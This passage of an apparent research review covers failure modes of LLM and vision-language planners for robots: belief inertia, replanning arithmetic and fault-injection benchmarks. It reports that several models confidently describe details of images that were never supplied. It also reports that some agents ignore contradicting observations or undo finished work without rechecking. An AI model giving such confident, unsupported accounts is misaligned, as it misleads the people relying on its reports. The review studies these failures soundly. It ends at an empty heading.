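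A false assumption of success does little harm if the next observation corrects it, but agents sometimes keep a belief that an observation contradicts. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "belief inertia". Its agents worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household described entirely in text. In one example, an agent reads that there is a knife on the countertop, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one.

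To read a belief, they appended a yes/no question to the agent's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the model's scores (ℓ) for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Some questions attract a "yes" whatever the history, so the researchers subtracted the difference that the same question produced without any history:

β = [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with history − [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] without history

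Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of β when the true answer was "no", so that positive values always meant a correct belief. For example, if the difference is −1.5 with the history and −0.5 without it, β is −1.0. If the key is in the box, this negative value means the belief is wrong. To check the probe, they compared its results with the agent's next written thought in 100 sampled cases. The two agreed 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes".

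They then collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored an important observation, and probed the belief at three moments. Before the action, the value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong belief. After the action but before the observation, the value was strongly wrong. After the observation, it moved slightly in the right direction but was still wrong.

The researchers chose these 100 cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the false final belief is expected, and the cases cannot show how common the problem is. The middle measurement is more informative because it shows that the agents formed the false belief when they acted, before there was an observation to ignore. A long, crowded history was not the main reason the belief survived, since the problem persisted in 95% of the cases when the prompt contained only the last two turns.

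When the researchers added a description of the true state to the prompt, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded much more often. So the agents could often do the task once they had the correct facts. But the added text also repeated the crucial observation just before the decision, and this emphasis may account for part of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, requires the model, before it chooses an action, to write what it expected the last action to do, whether the new observation agrees, and a revised description of the scene. The prompt already contains the new observation when the model writes its expectation, so the expectation is not a blind prediction, but the model still has to compare the two. The revised description replaces most of the history at the next step.

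The method raised success rates by an average of 10.4 percentage points in two small models, of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, that the researchers trained to use it. In the most striking case, the larger of the two went from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory. The average gain was 3.3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that they only prompted. Where DeepSeek already reasoned before every action, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 points, the smallest being one more task out of 140. Because only the small models were trained, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

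A more serious problem in applying this to robots is that their sensors can be wrong. ALFWorld's observations come straight from the simulator, so an agent should always believe them. A robot with a fallible sensor should be slower to change its beliefs. In the earlier gripper example, a reading of "empty" still left a 32% probability that the cup was held. Wang and colleagues warn that noisy or ambiguous feedback could make the updates unstable.

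The tendency also appears outside simulated households. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions about long conversations, with every necessary fact in the prompt. The model failed 36 of them, and LLM judges found that it had used an outdated or incomplete version of a fact in 16 of those failures. Human annotators tended to put fewer failures in this category, so 16 is probably too high.

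### Inventing a cause for a failure

The soap-bottle agent learned only that nothing had happened, because ALFWorld gives the same reply whether an agent is in the wrong place, has empty hands or faces a closed door. *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes the cycle that can follow. An agent that is wrong about where it is or what it is holding chooses an action that cannot work. The reply does not explain why the action failed, so the agent may change the wrong part of its belief, which leads to another impossible action and another uninformative reply.

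Suppose an agent wants to cool a mug, which requires standing at the fridge and holding the mug. It is 90% sure that it is at the fridge and, independently, 80% sure that it is holding the mug, and nothing else can go wrong. The action fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. After a failure, the probability that the agent is not holding the mug is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. This is the best single explanation, but it is wrong about 29% of the time. If the agent records it as a fact, it may search for a mug that it is already holding. ALFWorld lets an agent hold only one object, so its next attempt to pick something up will also fail, with the same message.

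Yuan and colleagues tested a system designed to break this cycle, but did not measure the cycle separately. The system adds to the prompt rules stating what each action requires, a record of the agent's location, hands and containers that ordinary code keeps up to date, and relevant past experiences. On 134 unfamiliar tasks, the success rate rose from 35.8% to 59.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.6% to 98.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

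Without the rules, all of the smaller model's failures were timeouts after 50 steps. Either the cycle or an aimless search would produce that pattern. The rules alone provided 14.9 of the smaller model's 23.9 points of improvement, so missing information about what actions require may hurt performance at least as much as false beliefs about the scene.

A guess about why an action failed can also remain in a system's memory after the failure. The system's memory held 157 "failure lessons", each pairing a failed action with a corrective rule, for example that the agent must have been in the wrong place. On cooling tasks, adding the memory to the rules lowered success from 13 of 21 to 10 of 21. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the stored lessons and the simulator's constraints. However, a difference of three tasks could easily be chance, and few studies have directly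 measured invented causes.

### Answering without a usable image

An LLM planner that receives text is given the facts about the scene. A VLM has to extract them from an image, and it often answers even when the image is unusable. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) tested 12 VLMs on questions about traffic scenes, using clean images, 15 kinds of corrupted image and completely black images. On multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%.

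This is partly because the questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, from which a model could infer how a car was probably moving. Not all the models behaved like GPT-4o, since the largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without images. Still, the result shows that a high score under bad conditions does not necessarily mean that a model interprets images well. The human participants scored 93.3% with clean images but were much less accurate with corrupted ones.

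The models seldom mentioned the image corruption unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions. The models gave more uncertain answers and sometimes replied that the image did not allow a judgement. The benchmark marks that reply as wrong, although it would often be correct in real driving.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five newer VLMs of up to 10 billion parameters, under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. On questions from French driving-theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than about two points, perhaps because the models can answer many of them from general knowledge of driving. Corruption had a larger effect on questions about particular objects in the scene. Under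 glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these questions fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, so this model had been using the image.

The model's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 49.5 points with clean images to 63.4 with glare. If the model was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. A planner that takes another observation only when its confidence is low would have had no more reason to do so with glare.

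Newer and larger models also describe images that do not exist. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about an image without attaching one. Averaged over 20 categories, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that are common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When told there was no image and asked to guess, the models answered more cautiously and less accurately. As in the driving study, the models answered differently depending on what they were told about the image, so software that detects a camera failure should report it to the planner.

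These were general and medical questions, not robot tasks. Further training can make unsupported answers rarer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to refuse when the image was blank or did not match the question. Across 10 base models, unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused some questions when the image was valid. They stopped answering from blank images. Most of the remaining errors came from real images of the right kind that were not the ones in question. For a robot, an old frame of the same kitchen would be this kind of image.

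One way to look for this problem is to ask the same question with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label suspect answers. An unchanged answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model ignored the image. If a model's default answer is that cups are on tables, and the cup is on the table, its answer will be the same whether or not it used the image.

### Does more reasoning help?

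More capable models make fewer of these errors in some tests. Without any of the aids from *RPMS*, ALFWorld success rose from 35.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 86.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence is mixed on whether models that reason at length before answering will solve the problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning. In VirtualHome, reasoning cut the share of absent objects from 12.7% to 5.7% when the scene used different names, and from 2.1% to 0.6% when the instruction mentioned something that wasn't there. But it raised the share from 14.4% to 22.4% when a needed object was missing, and from 18.4% to 36.0% when the whole scene was unrelated. Reasoning seems to have helped the model match the instruction's words to the scene, but hurt when it should have stopped.

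The written reasoning of two smaller models suggests why. One was asked to wash clothes in a scene that contained only a table, a cupboard and a plate. It wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, then added that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". It resolved the conflict by following the instruction rather than the list. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to produce such an argument.

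Yeke and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in the GPT-5.4 family, where higher reasoning effort made the models less likely to decline. In Fan and colleagues' chat test of 50 questions, accuracy was 84% without reasoning and 76% with it. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that reasoning helped.

Models may improve, and today's best may already do better than the ones in these tests. But adding a paragraph to the prompt that gave GPT-5.4 Mini permission to decline raised its rate of declining from 15% to 88%. No increase in reasoning effort had nearly as large an effect. This suggests that the problem has more to do with what developers reward and what prompts allow than with a lack of intelligence, and general progress may not change either of those. Asadi and colleagues found that some newer models described missing images more often than their predecessors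 had.

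## Does replanning correct errors or compound them?

Replanning can correct errors or compound them. Mistakes accumulate over a long task because any of its many steps can go wrong. However, a robot that looks again after each step can repair them. Both arguments hold under their own assumptions, but neither set of assumptions fits a robot whose camera has been knocked out of position.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

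Let p be the probability that a single step is correct. If p is the same for every step, the steps are independent, and nothing ever corrects a mistake, then

P(success over t steps) = p^t

At p = 99%, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. Setting p^t to 0.5 gives the length of task that the system completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If accuracy per step is constant and errors are never corrected, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error at 99% accuracy, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion that this improvement, which looks tiny in a test of single steps, makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

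The formula leaves out replanning, which is meant to correct mistakes. If replanning repairs a failed step with probability c, the effective accuracy per step is p + (1 − p)c. With p = 99% and c = 90%, the effective accuracy is 99.9%, which extends the longest feasible task from 69 steps to 693 without making any single action more reliable. This is a strong argument that replanning corrects errors.

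But replanning can also ruin a step that went right, for example when the planner wrongly believes that the cup isn't on the shelf and moves it. If this happens to a correct step with probability h, then

effective accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c

With h = 1%, the effective accuracy is 98.9% and the half-success length is 63 steps, which is worse than never replanning. Correct steps outnumber failed ones by 99 to 1, so a low rate of needless interference can outweigh a high rate of useful repair. As a robot's individual actions become more reliable, it takes less needless interference to make replanning harmful.

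### Retries that share a fault

The value of c also depends on why the step failed. Suppose each attempt to grasp the cup succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. Now suppose a persistent fault, such as a shifted camera, makes every attempt fail in 20% of episodes. The success rate over three attempts falls to 0.8 × 97.3% = 77.8%, and more retries cannot raise it above 80%.

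| Attempts allowed | Success, independent failures only | Success, persistent fault in 20% of episodes | Probability of the fault if all attempts have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 72.8% | 74% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 77.8% | 90% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 80% | Almost 100% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. A first failure is weak evidence of a persistent fault, but after three failures the fault is very likely, and a fourth attempt would succeed only about 7% of the time. Each failure is therefore also a reason to consider alternatives to retrying.

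Real failures look much more like the third column than the second. In *Spotter*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two learned robot policies, neither of which is an LLM planner. Whenever a grasp failed, they rewound the simulation to just before the mistake and let the policy try three more times with different random seeds. This repaired fewer than one in ten of the failed grasps, which is what three independent attempts would achieve if each had about a 3% chance of success. The same policies completed more than half of their pick-and-place tasks. When a perfect detector reported each failure and the arm backed off and tried again, overall success rose only from 66.7% to 67.1% for one policy and from 62.5% to 63.1% for the other.

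LLM agents also tend to fail repeatedly for the same reason. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) tests language models controlling a simulated arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach, such as a card too thin to pinch while it lies flat. On the tasks where the scene could be reset after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 45% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, it would succeed within three attempts 83% of the time, but it did so only 62% of the time when a fresh agent with no memory made each retry.

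Within a single attempt, however, the agents corrected many of their errors. GPT-6 Astra completed 50% of all trials at the first attempt, but only 6.7% without an error. If no error could be repaired, as in the p^t formula, its success rate would have been about an eighth as high.

### The physical cost of another attempt

A robot's failed attempt may change the scene, so trying again can be harder for a robot than for a chatbot. Li and colleagues distinguish failed grasps that move nothing from those that knock the object over. The robot can undo the first kind by returning its arm, but after the second it has to find the object again. If the object has fallen to the floor out of view, the robot may be unable to finish the task.

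Retries do the most damage in episodes where they cannot help. If one failed grasp in ten knocks the cup out of reach, a healthy robot that succeeds on 70% of attempts and may try three times loses the cup in 4% of episodes. A robot with a persistent fault that makes every grasp fail loses it in 27% of episodes after three attempts and in 65% after ten.

An attempt can even create a new sensing fault. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent moved a real robot arm into an unusual posture, and the arm's elbow struck a camera. The agent recalibrated the camera and then avoided such postures. If it had not noticed the bump, it would have made its later attempts with worse information than its first. On another robot, a turn the agent had planned swung the base into a cabinet.

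Agents also often damage completed work. In the 13 LEAF tasks that recorded such damage, later actions undid a finished step in 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts and about half of GPT-6 Astra's, for example by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. The agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of those attempts. According to Xie and colleagues, agents seldom rechecked a step after marking it complete in their plans.

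### Which errors does a new plan remove?

*REAP* (Swoboda and Geffner, 2026) compared replanning after several kinds of error. Its planner is a search guided by a neural network, not a language model. A simulated arm has to pick up a particular cylinder from a crowded table, often after moving others out of the way. The planner represents the table as a grid of cells 40 mm wide, each empty or occupied. When the observed state differed from the expected one, the system could replan once.

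The researchers introduced three kinds of error. They misreported whether cells were occupied, made grasps fail at random, or shifted each placed cylinder by a random distance.

| Error | Episodes finished without replanning | Episodes recovered by one replan, among those that replanned |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% of cells misreported | 79–87% | 91–100% |
| 2–10% of grasps fail | 75–90% | 85–100% |
| Typical placement error of 2 mm | 82–85% | 55–60% |
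| Typical placement error of 5 mm | 72–73% | 15–19% |
| Typical placement error of 10 mm | 51–52% | 7–8% |

(The ranges cover the different error rates and two versions of the search.)

A misreported cell is a transient error. The next observation shows the true state, and a plan made from it is as good as the original. A cylinder that stands 10 mm off centre stays there, and the grid cannot represent the offset. The new plan, like the old one, is made as if the cylinder were in the middle of its cell, and it often fails in the same way.

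A better planner would not solve this. Errors degraded both versions of the search in much the same way, although one solved 96% of the problems without added errors and the other 88%. Swoboda and Geffner conclude that the system needs to represent exact positions, or at least check each action against the observed scene. An LLM planner that receives only relations such as on(cup, shelf) has the same limitation.

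The experiment favors replanning in one respect, because the observation after a misreported cell was always correct. A camera knocked out of position would repeat the same wrong report. The placement drift is an error in the arm's movements that the state description omits, so the drift result isolates the effect of missing information and does not measure the effect of a biased camera.

### Replanning from an image

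Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues (2025) tested replanning with a VLM in *LERa* ("Look, Explain, Replan"). When a separate checker reports that an action has failed, the VLM describes the camera image and suggests why the action failed. It then explains how to change the plan and writes a new one using only actions the robot can perform.

To isolate replanning, the researchers started each simulated robot with a correct plan and then introduced a surprise. In half the household episodes they had changed the state of an object, for example by leaving open a microwave that the plan told the robot to open. In the block-stacking tasks, the robot randomly dropped blocks. They compared LERa with no replanning and with a VLM that wrote the new plan in a single step. These are the results with GPT-4o as the VLM:

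| Test | No replanning | One-step replanning | LERa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome household tasks | 50% | 52% | 94% |
| ALFRED household tasks, unfamiliar rooms | 32% | 32% | 54% |
| Block stacking with random drops | 19% | 67% | 67% |

In VirtualHome, LERa solved most of the episodes that would otherwise have failed because of the changed objects. In block stacking, it was no better than one-step replanning, and a version that received no image did better than both, with a 75% success rate. A dropped block is a transient failure, and often the robot only has to pick it up again, so a detailed diagnosis adds little. Some of the remaining failures were new errors caused by replanning. The VLM corrected the drop but overlooked the blocks already in place, and the robot moved them. This was more common with smaller models.

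The checker in these tests was nearly perfect. In a further test on ALFRED with a weaker VLM, Pchelintsev and colleagues used a checker from an earlier system, which was wrong about 2.5% of the time, and artificial ones that gave the wrong verdict at random 5%, 10% or 15% of the time. Success in unfamiliar rooms was as follows:

| Checker's error rate | Without LERa | With LERa |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% | 32% | 47% |
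| 5% | 25% | 36% |
| 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 15% | 13% | 21% |

LERa helped at every checker error rate. But the robot did worse with LERa and a checker that was wrong 10% of the time than with no replanning and a checker that was wrong 2.5% of the time. False verdicts accumulate as other errors do, so a checker with a 10% error rate gets every verdict right over a ten-action plan only 35% of the time. The checker's errors in these tests were random, so a second check would often have exposed them, unlike errors caused by a biased camera.

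On a real robot arm, LERa replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 94%, and the researchers report no comparison without LERa. In one trial, a retry happened to expose a sensing error. The object detector had labelled a green pear as an apple, so the plan included picking up an apple, and the grasp failed. LERa first had the robot try again, which turned the pear slightly. From the new angle, the VLM recognised that it was not an apple and dropped that step from the plan.

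### Does a record of past failures help?

An LLM planner usually keeps its earlier actions and their results in the prompt. That record could help it avoid repeating a mistake, or it could make further mistakes more likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested the second possibility with a task that requires only looking up numbers and adding them. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word and must add its number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by whether the total had changed by the right amount, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. They then edited the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers incorrect.

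The more errors were planted in a model's earlier answers, the less accurate it was at turn 100, an effect called self-conditioning. Larger models coped much better with a long history, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the prompt left out their old reasoning, which made each turn more of a fresh start. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

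Self-conditioning undermines the assumption that p is constant, since a mistake can lower the accuracy of later steps. This implies less for robots than it might seem, because the addition task never shows the model the correct total, whereas a robot that believes it is holding a cup may see an empty gripper in the next image. Ignoring that image would be belief inertia, a different problem. The errors planted in the addition task also gave the model no useful information, while a failed grasp can show a robot where the cup is not. Deleting old turns improved accuracy in the addition task because the model needs only the latest total, but a robot that forgets earlier turns may also forget which cupboards it has searched.

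In a household simulation, failed actions in a model's history had a real but modest effect on its later success. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, paused a small model, Qwen3-8B, partway through tasks in ALFWorld and inserted one to three failed actions into its history, leaving the simulated house unchanged. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. In ordinary runs, the same model succeeded 40% of the time when its history contained no failures and 7% when failures made up at least 40% of it. Most of that gap probably arises because hard tasks produce more failures.

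Keeping a record of past failures can also help an agent recover. In LEAF, agents that kept their full history did much better on retries than fresh agents. After three attempts, GPT-6 Astra reached 86% with its history and 62% without it, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 79% and 58%. These agents reasoned at length before acting, which fits the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning. They also received a correct verdict and a freshly reset scene after each failed attempt, neither of which a robot in someone's kitchen would normally get.

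Three of the LEAF tasks resemble the knocked-camera case. A constant offset shifts every commanded position, height or wrist angle, so the gripper misses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved all nine trials of these tasks at the first attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved eight, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. A strong agent can therefore overcome a persistent fault if it can see the miss and adjust its aim. However, the images in these tasks were accurate, so the agents could see the error reliably.

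When the cause was harder to see, the history helped less. In one task, a card has a hidden weight at one end and tips off a shelf if the robot slides that end out first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 slid out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. Across the tasks with hidden geometry or physics, the two models often attributed the failure to a slip and changed the speed or the force. Xie and colleagues then gave new agents the records of failed attempts and varied what else they told them. When told only that the attempt had failed, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 43% of the time. When also told the size of the error and its hidden cause, it recovered 93% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra went from 29% to 71%. The agents could usually carry out the repair once they knew what had gone wrong, but they had trouble working that out themselves.

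A prompt can address part of this problem. When the researchers told GPT-6.1 Sol to test its physical assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps, and change at least one important choice on each retry, its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%.

### Replanning too often

Frequent replanning can correct errors sooner by using new observations, and it raised success rates in some experiments. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller that is not a language model pushed a block to a target. It succeeded in an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. *PilotRL* (2025) reports a similar result for a small language model in BabyAI, a simulated world. Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the success rate by about 15%. But the observations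 in BabyAI are accurate, and *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether frequent replanning helps language models, since each new plan is another opportunity for an error.

One danger is plan switching, in which a robot keeps revising the first few steps of its plan although nothing important has changed. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes this in robots, again without language models. Tiny changes in the estimated cost of a route, or sensor data that arrive out of sync, are enough to cause it. Suppose two routes to the shelf take 10.0 and 10.2 seconds, and the planner's estimate of each has a random error of half a second. The planner will choose the slower route 39% of the time. A robot that replans while both routes are still open may turn back several times and lose far more than the 0.2 seconds it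 could save by taking the faster route.

The usual remedy is to make switching harder. If the robot leaves the faster route only when the other appears to save more than a second, the chance of a wrong switch at each replan falls from 39% to under 5%. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts that limiting switches will matter more as language models make planning easier. An agent that can replan with almost no effort and always takes the best plan will revise at nearly every disturbance, unless its designer adds a penalty for changing the plan.

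Another remedy is to replan only for a good reason. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes an agent that measures how much its surroundings have changed since it made the plan and replans only when the change exceeds a threshold. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an LLM agent works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its predictions. The agent usually replanned fewer than ten times per episode, while simpler triggers such as a timer typically caused tens to more than a hundred replans, with about the same reward.

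Neither remedy prevents endless repair, in which the robot keeps fixing something that isn't broken. When the camera makes everything look 4 cm lower, the earlier shelf check, which has a 3 cm tolerance, accepts a correctly placed cup only 31% of the time. If the robot picks the cup up and places it again after each rejection, it will make about three placements on average before the check passes. If it averages 16 frames for each check, the acceptance rate drops to 2.3% and the average rises to about 44 placements. Each new placement is a sensible response to the reported state. But if each one carries a 2% risk of dropping the cup, the robot eventually drops it in 4% of episodes with the single-frame check and in 46% with the 16-frame check.

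## What do tests with injected faults and real robots show?

When a robot drops a cup, the language model may have chosen the wrong action, the camera may have supplied a wrong position, or the gripper may have slipped. Experimenters cannot distinguish these causes from the success rate alone. They can distinguish some of them by rerunning the episodes with a different planner but the same starting positions, injected faults and random seeds (the numbers that determine every chance event in a simulation). If the robot drops the same cups with both planners, the language model probably didn't cause the failures.

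The gap between the language model and such a matched baseline depends on the information the second planner gets. Suppose a language model completes 50% of tasks with a faulty camera, while a conventional planner completes 55% with the same faulty images and 90% with the correct positions. The camera fault lowers the conventional planner's completion rate by 35 percentage points, and the language model is only 5 points worse when both have the same information. An experimenter who gave the conventional planner the correct positions would see a 40-point gap and might blame the language model for all of it.

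### The same faults with two planners

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared Llama-3, a small open-weight language model, with a scripted planner. A simulated arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. Each planner ran 75 episodes, with matching seeds and faults.

| Fault | What it did | Scripted planner | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensor lag | Reported an old position of the block | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
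| Grip slip | Sometimes loosened the grip during the lift | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Reach error | Shifted every commanded position by 7 to 26 cm | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Corrupted output | Deleted or garbled parts of the written plan | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Lag and slip together | | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All episodes | | 48 of 75 (64%) | 33 of 75 (44%) |

With the corrupted-output episodes excluded, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes (55%). Joy concludes that physical and sensing faults affect language models and deterministic planners equally, and that the overall gap comes from the text interface between the model and the robot.

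The conclusion about the interface is right, but the experiment's design nearly guaranteed it. The scripted planner passes its plan to the robot as data in memory and never writes text, so corrupted text could not affect it. When Llama-3's text was malformed, a validation program rejected it and the episode ended before the robot moved. A system that asked the model to rewrite the plan might have recovered many of these episodes. The fault also seems to have occurred more often than intended. By the paper's formula, the mildest setting should corrupt 46% of plans, yet all five episodes failed, which would happen only about 2% of the time at that rate.

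The sensor lag was too weak to test much. Joy requested delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulation had run for only half a second before the planner looked at the scene, so no older position was available. The block had dropped 2.5 cm onto the table in that time, so a delayed reading could be off by at most 2.5 cm, which is within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 cm, as given by Joy. The scripted planner read the block's true position directly from the simulator. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence of how either planner would cope with an error large enough to affect the grasp.

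The two planners' results were almost certain to agree for grip slip. The simulator made one random draw per lift, and because the seeds matched, the block slipped in the same episodes for both planners. Neither could respond to a slip, because each wrote a single plan at the start and never revised it. The experiment therefore contains no replanning, and Joy leaves regrasping to future work.

The reach error is the closest of the four faults to the knocked camera, since Joy intends it to imitate a miscalibrated camera, among other things. Both planners always failed under this fault. At the middle severity, Llama-3 left the block 32 cm from the centre of the target zone, and the scripted planner left it 22 cm away. Llama-3 also violated the workspace limits at all three severities, while the scripted planner did so only at the highest. These differences rest on very little data, because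 all five episodes within each severity ended with exactly the same placement error and so amount to one observation repeated five times.

A planner cannot correct a constant offset unless it can see the result. In the LEAF tests, strong agents that could see each miss overcame such offsets. Joy's matched design is sound, but it needs planners that receive the same degraded readings and can act on the results.

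### Camera faults with current models

A test that comes closer to this contradicts Joy's conclusion. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four current models the same simulated tasks, with the same seeds and supporting software, and repeated the tasks under altered conditions. The models choose the gripper's target positions themselves, which an LLM planner usually does not do. After each short motion, they receive new images and can change their plan.

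The degraded images included random frame loss on all three cameras, obstructed lenses and several types of noise. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give credit for partial progress:

| Model | Normal conditions | Degraded images | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

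A sensing fault can harm some planners much more than others. Degraded images lowered Sol's score by 0.77 and Opus's by 0.20, although the two scored almost the same under normal conditions. The models received the same kinds of bad image through the same software, so most of that difference must come from the models. Sol handled the moved camera better than any of the others, so it was not fragile in general.

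The test ran each model only once on each case, and Argon used a lower reasoning setting. The published scores combine frame loss, obstruction and noise, so they do not show which of these caused Sol's failures. The moved-camera case may also be easier than one in which a robot's camera is knocked out of place unnoticed. The models receive calibration data that describe where the cameras are. If those data were updated when the camera moved, the models had correct information about the new viewpoint, which the robot would lack.

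In tests with only GPT-6 Astra, Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the supporting software. In one version, the model no longer received a report comparing the requested motion with the actual motion, though it still received the images and the arm's measured position. The number of tasks completed fell from nine to eight out of ten, which could easily be chance, but the average number of planning decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Poor feedback can thus lead to more replanning before it causes tasks to fail.

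### What the agent believes and what is true

Unlike these two experiments, Cheng and colleagues' kitchen benchmark, Ego2World, makes the planner's belief explicit. The researchers converted annotations of 101 real cooking videos into a symbolic world, where a graph hidden from the agent stores the true place and state of every object. The agent gets a photograph of its current area, taken at the start of the episode, and a text describing what has changed there since. When an action fails, the agent also learns the first condition that was not met. It builds its own graph from this information and uses that graph to plan and replan.

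One recorded episode shows how the two graphs can diverge. The agent had moved a kettle from a cupboard to the sink to fill it. A few steps later, it relied on an outdated memory entry and planned to take the kettle out of the cupboard. The action failed, the agent corrected the entry, and the new plan started at the sink.

Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of using a language model:

| Agent | Overlap with the cook's actions | Key actions completed | Tasks successful |
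|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one plan and gets no feedback | 0.72 | 19% | 43% |
| Replans from feedback, keeps no belief graph | 0.82 | 53% | 64% |
| Replans from feedback and keeps a belief graph | 0.77 | 73% | 89% |

(Overlap is an F1 score, which is 1 when the agent's types of action match those in the video exactly.)

The agent in the middle row chose actions that looked most like the cook's, yet it completed far fewer tasks than the agent below it. In another comparison of seven agents, a classical symbolic planner had the highest overlap, 0.86, but completed the smallest share of key actions, 58%. A plan can contain the right kinds of action and still fail because the agent pours the milk into the wrong cup or tries to open the machine before reaching it. Benchmarks that score a written plan by its resemblance to a reference plan will therefore overstate how well the plan would work.

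The table is weaker evidence for the belief graph itself. The two upper success rates correspond to 40 and 59 of 92 tasks. The bottom rate, 89.4%, is impossible with 92 tasks, but it equals 42 of 47 and matches the figure Cheng and colleagues report elsewhere for a 47-task subset, so some of the gap may come from easier tasks. On that subset, an agent with feedback but no lasting memory succeeded 44 times, slightly more often than the agent that had memory and could request more images.

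The direct tests of memory are also inconclusive. The agent completed 13 of 17 tasks (76%) with only the graph of objects, 14 (82%) with only a record of its past actions, and 15 (88%) with both. None of these differences is statistically significant. A version with no memory scored 20%, but the researchers list it outside their directly comparable results.

In longer sessions, where the kitchen was not reset between tasks, memory cut image queries from 8.0 to about 3.5 per task across 197 tasks. It did not reliably raise success. In a paired comparison, success was 4 points lower with full memory than with none, with a 95% interval from 19 points lower to 11 points higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that memory without forgetting fills up with outdated entries and similar-looking ingredients, so the agent spends less time looking but sometimes picks the wrong item.

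All of this happened with accurate feedback. When the agent looked for the kettle in the cupboard, the simulator reported that the kettle was at the sink. Cheng and colleagues left out perception noise on purpose, to isolate how agents maintain their beliefs. Their agents can hold incomplete or outdated beliefs, but they never receive a false sensor reading, such as a wrong location for the kettle.

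### Two systems on real robots

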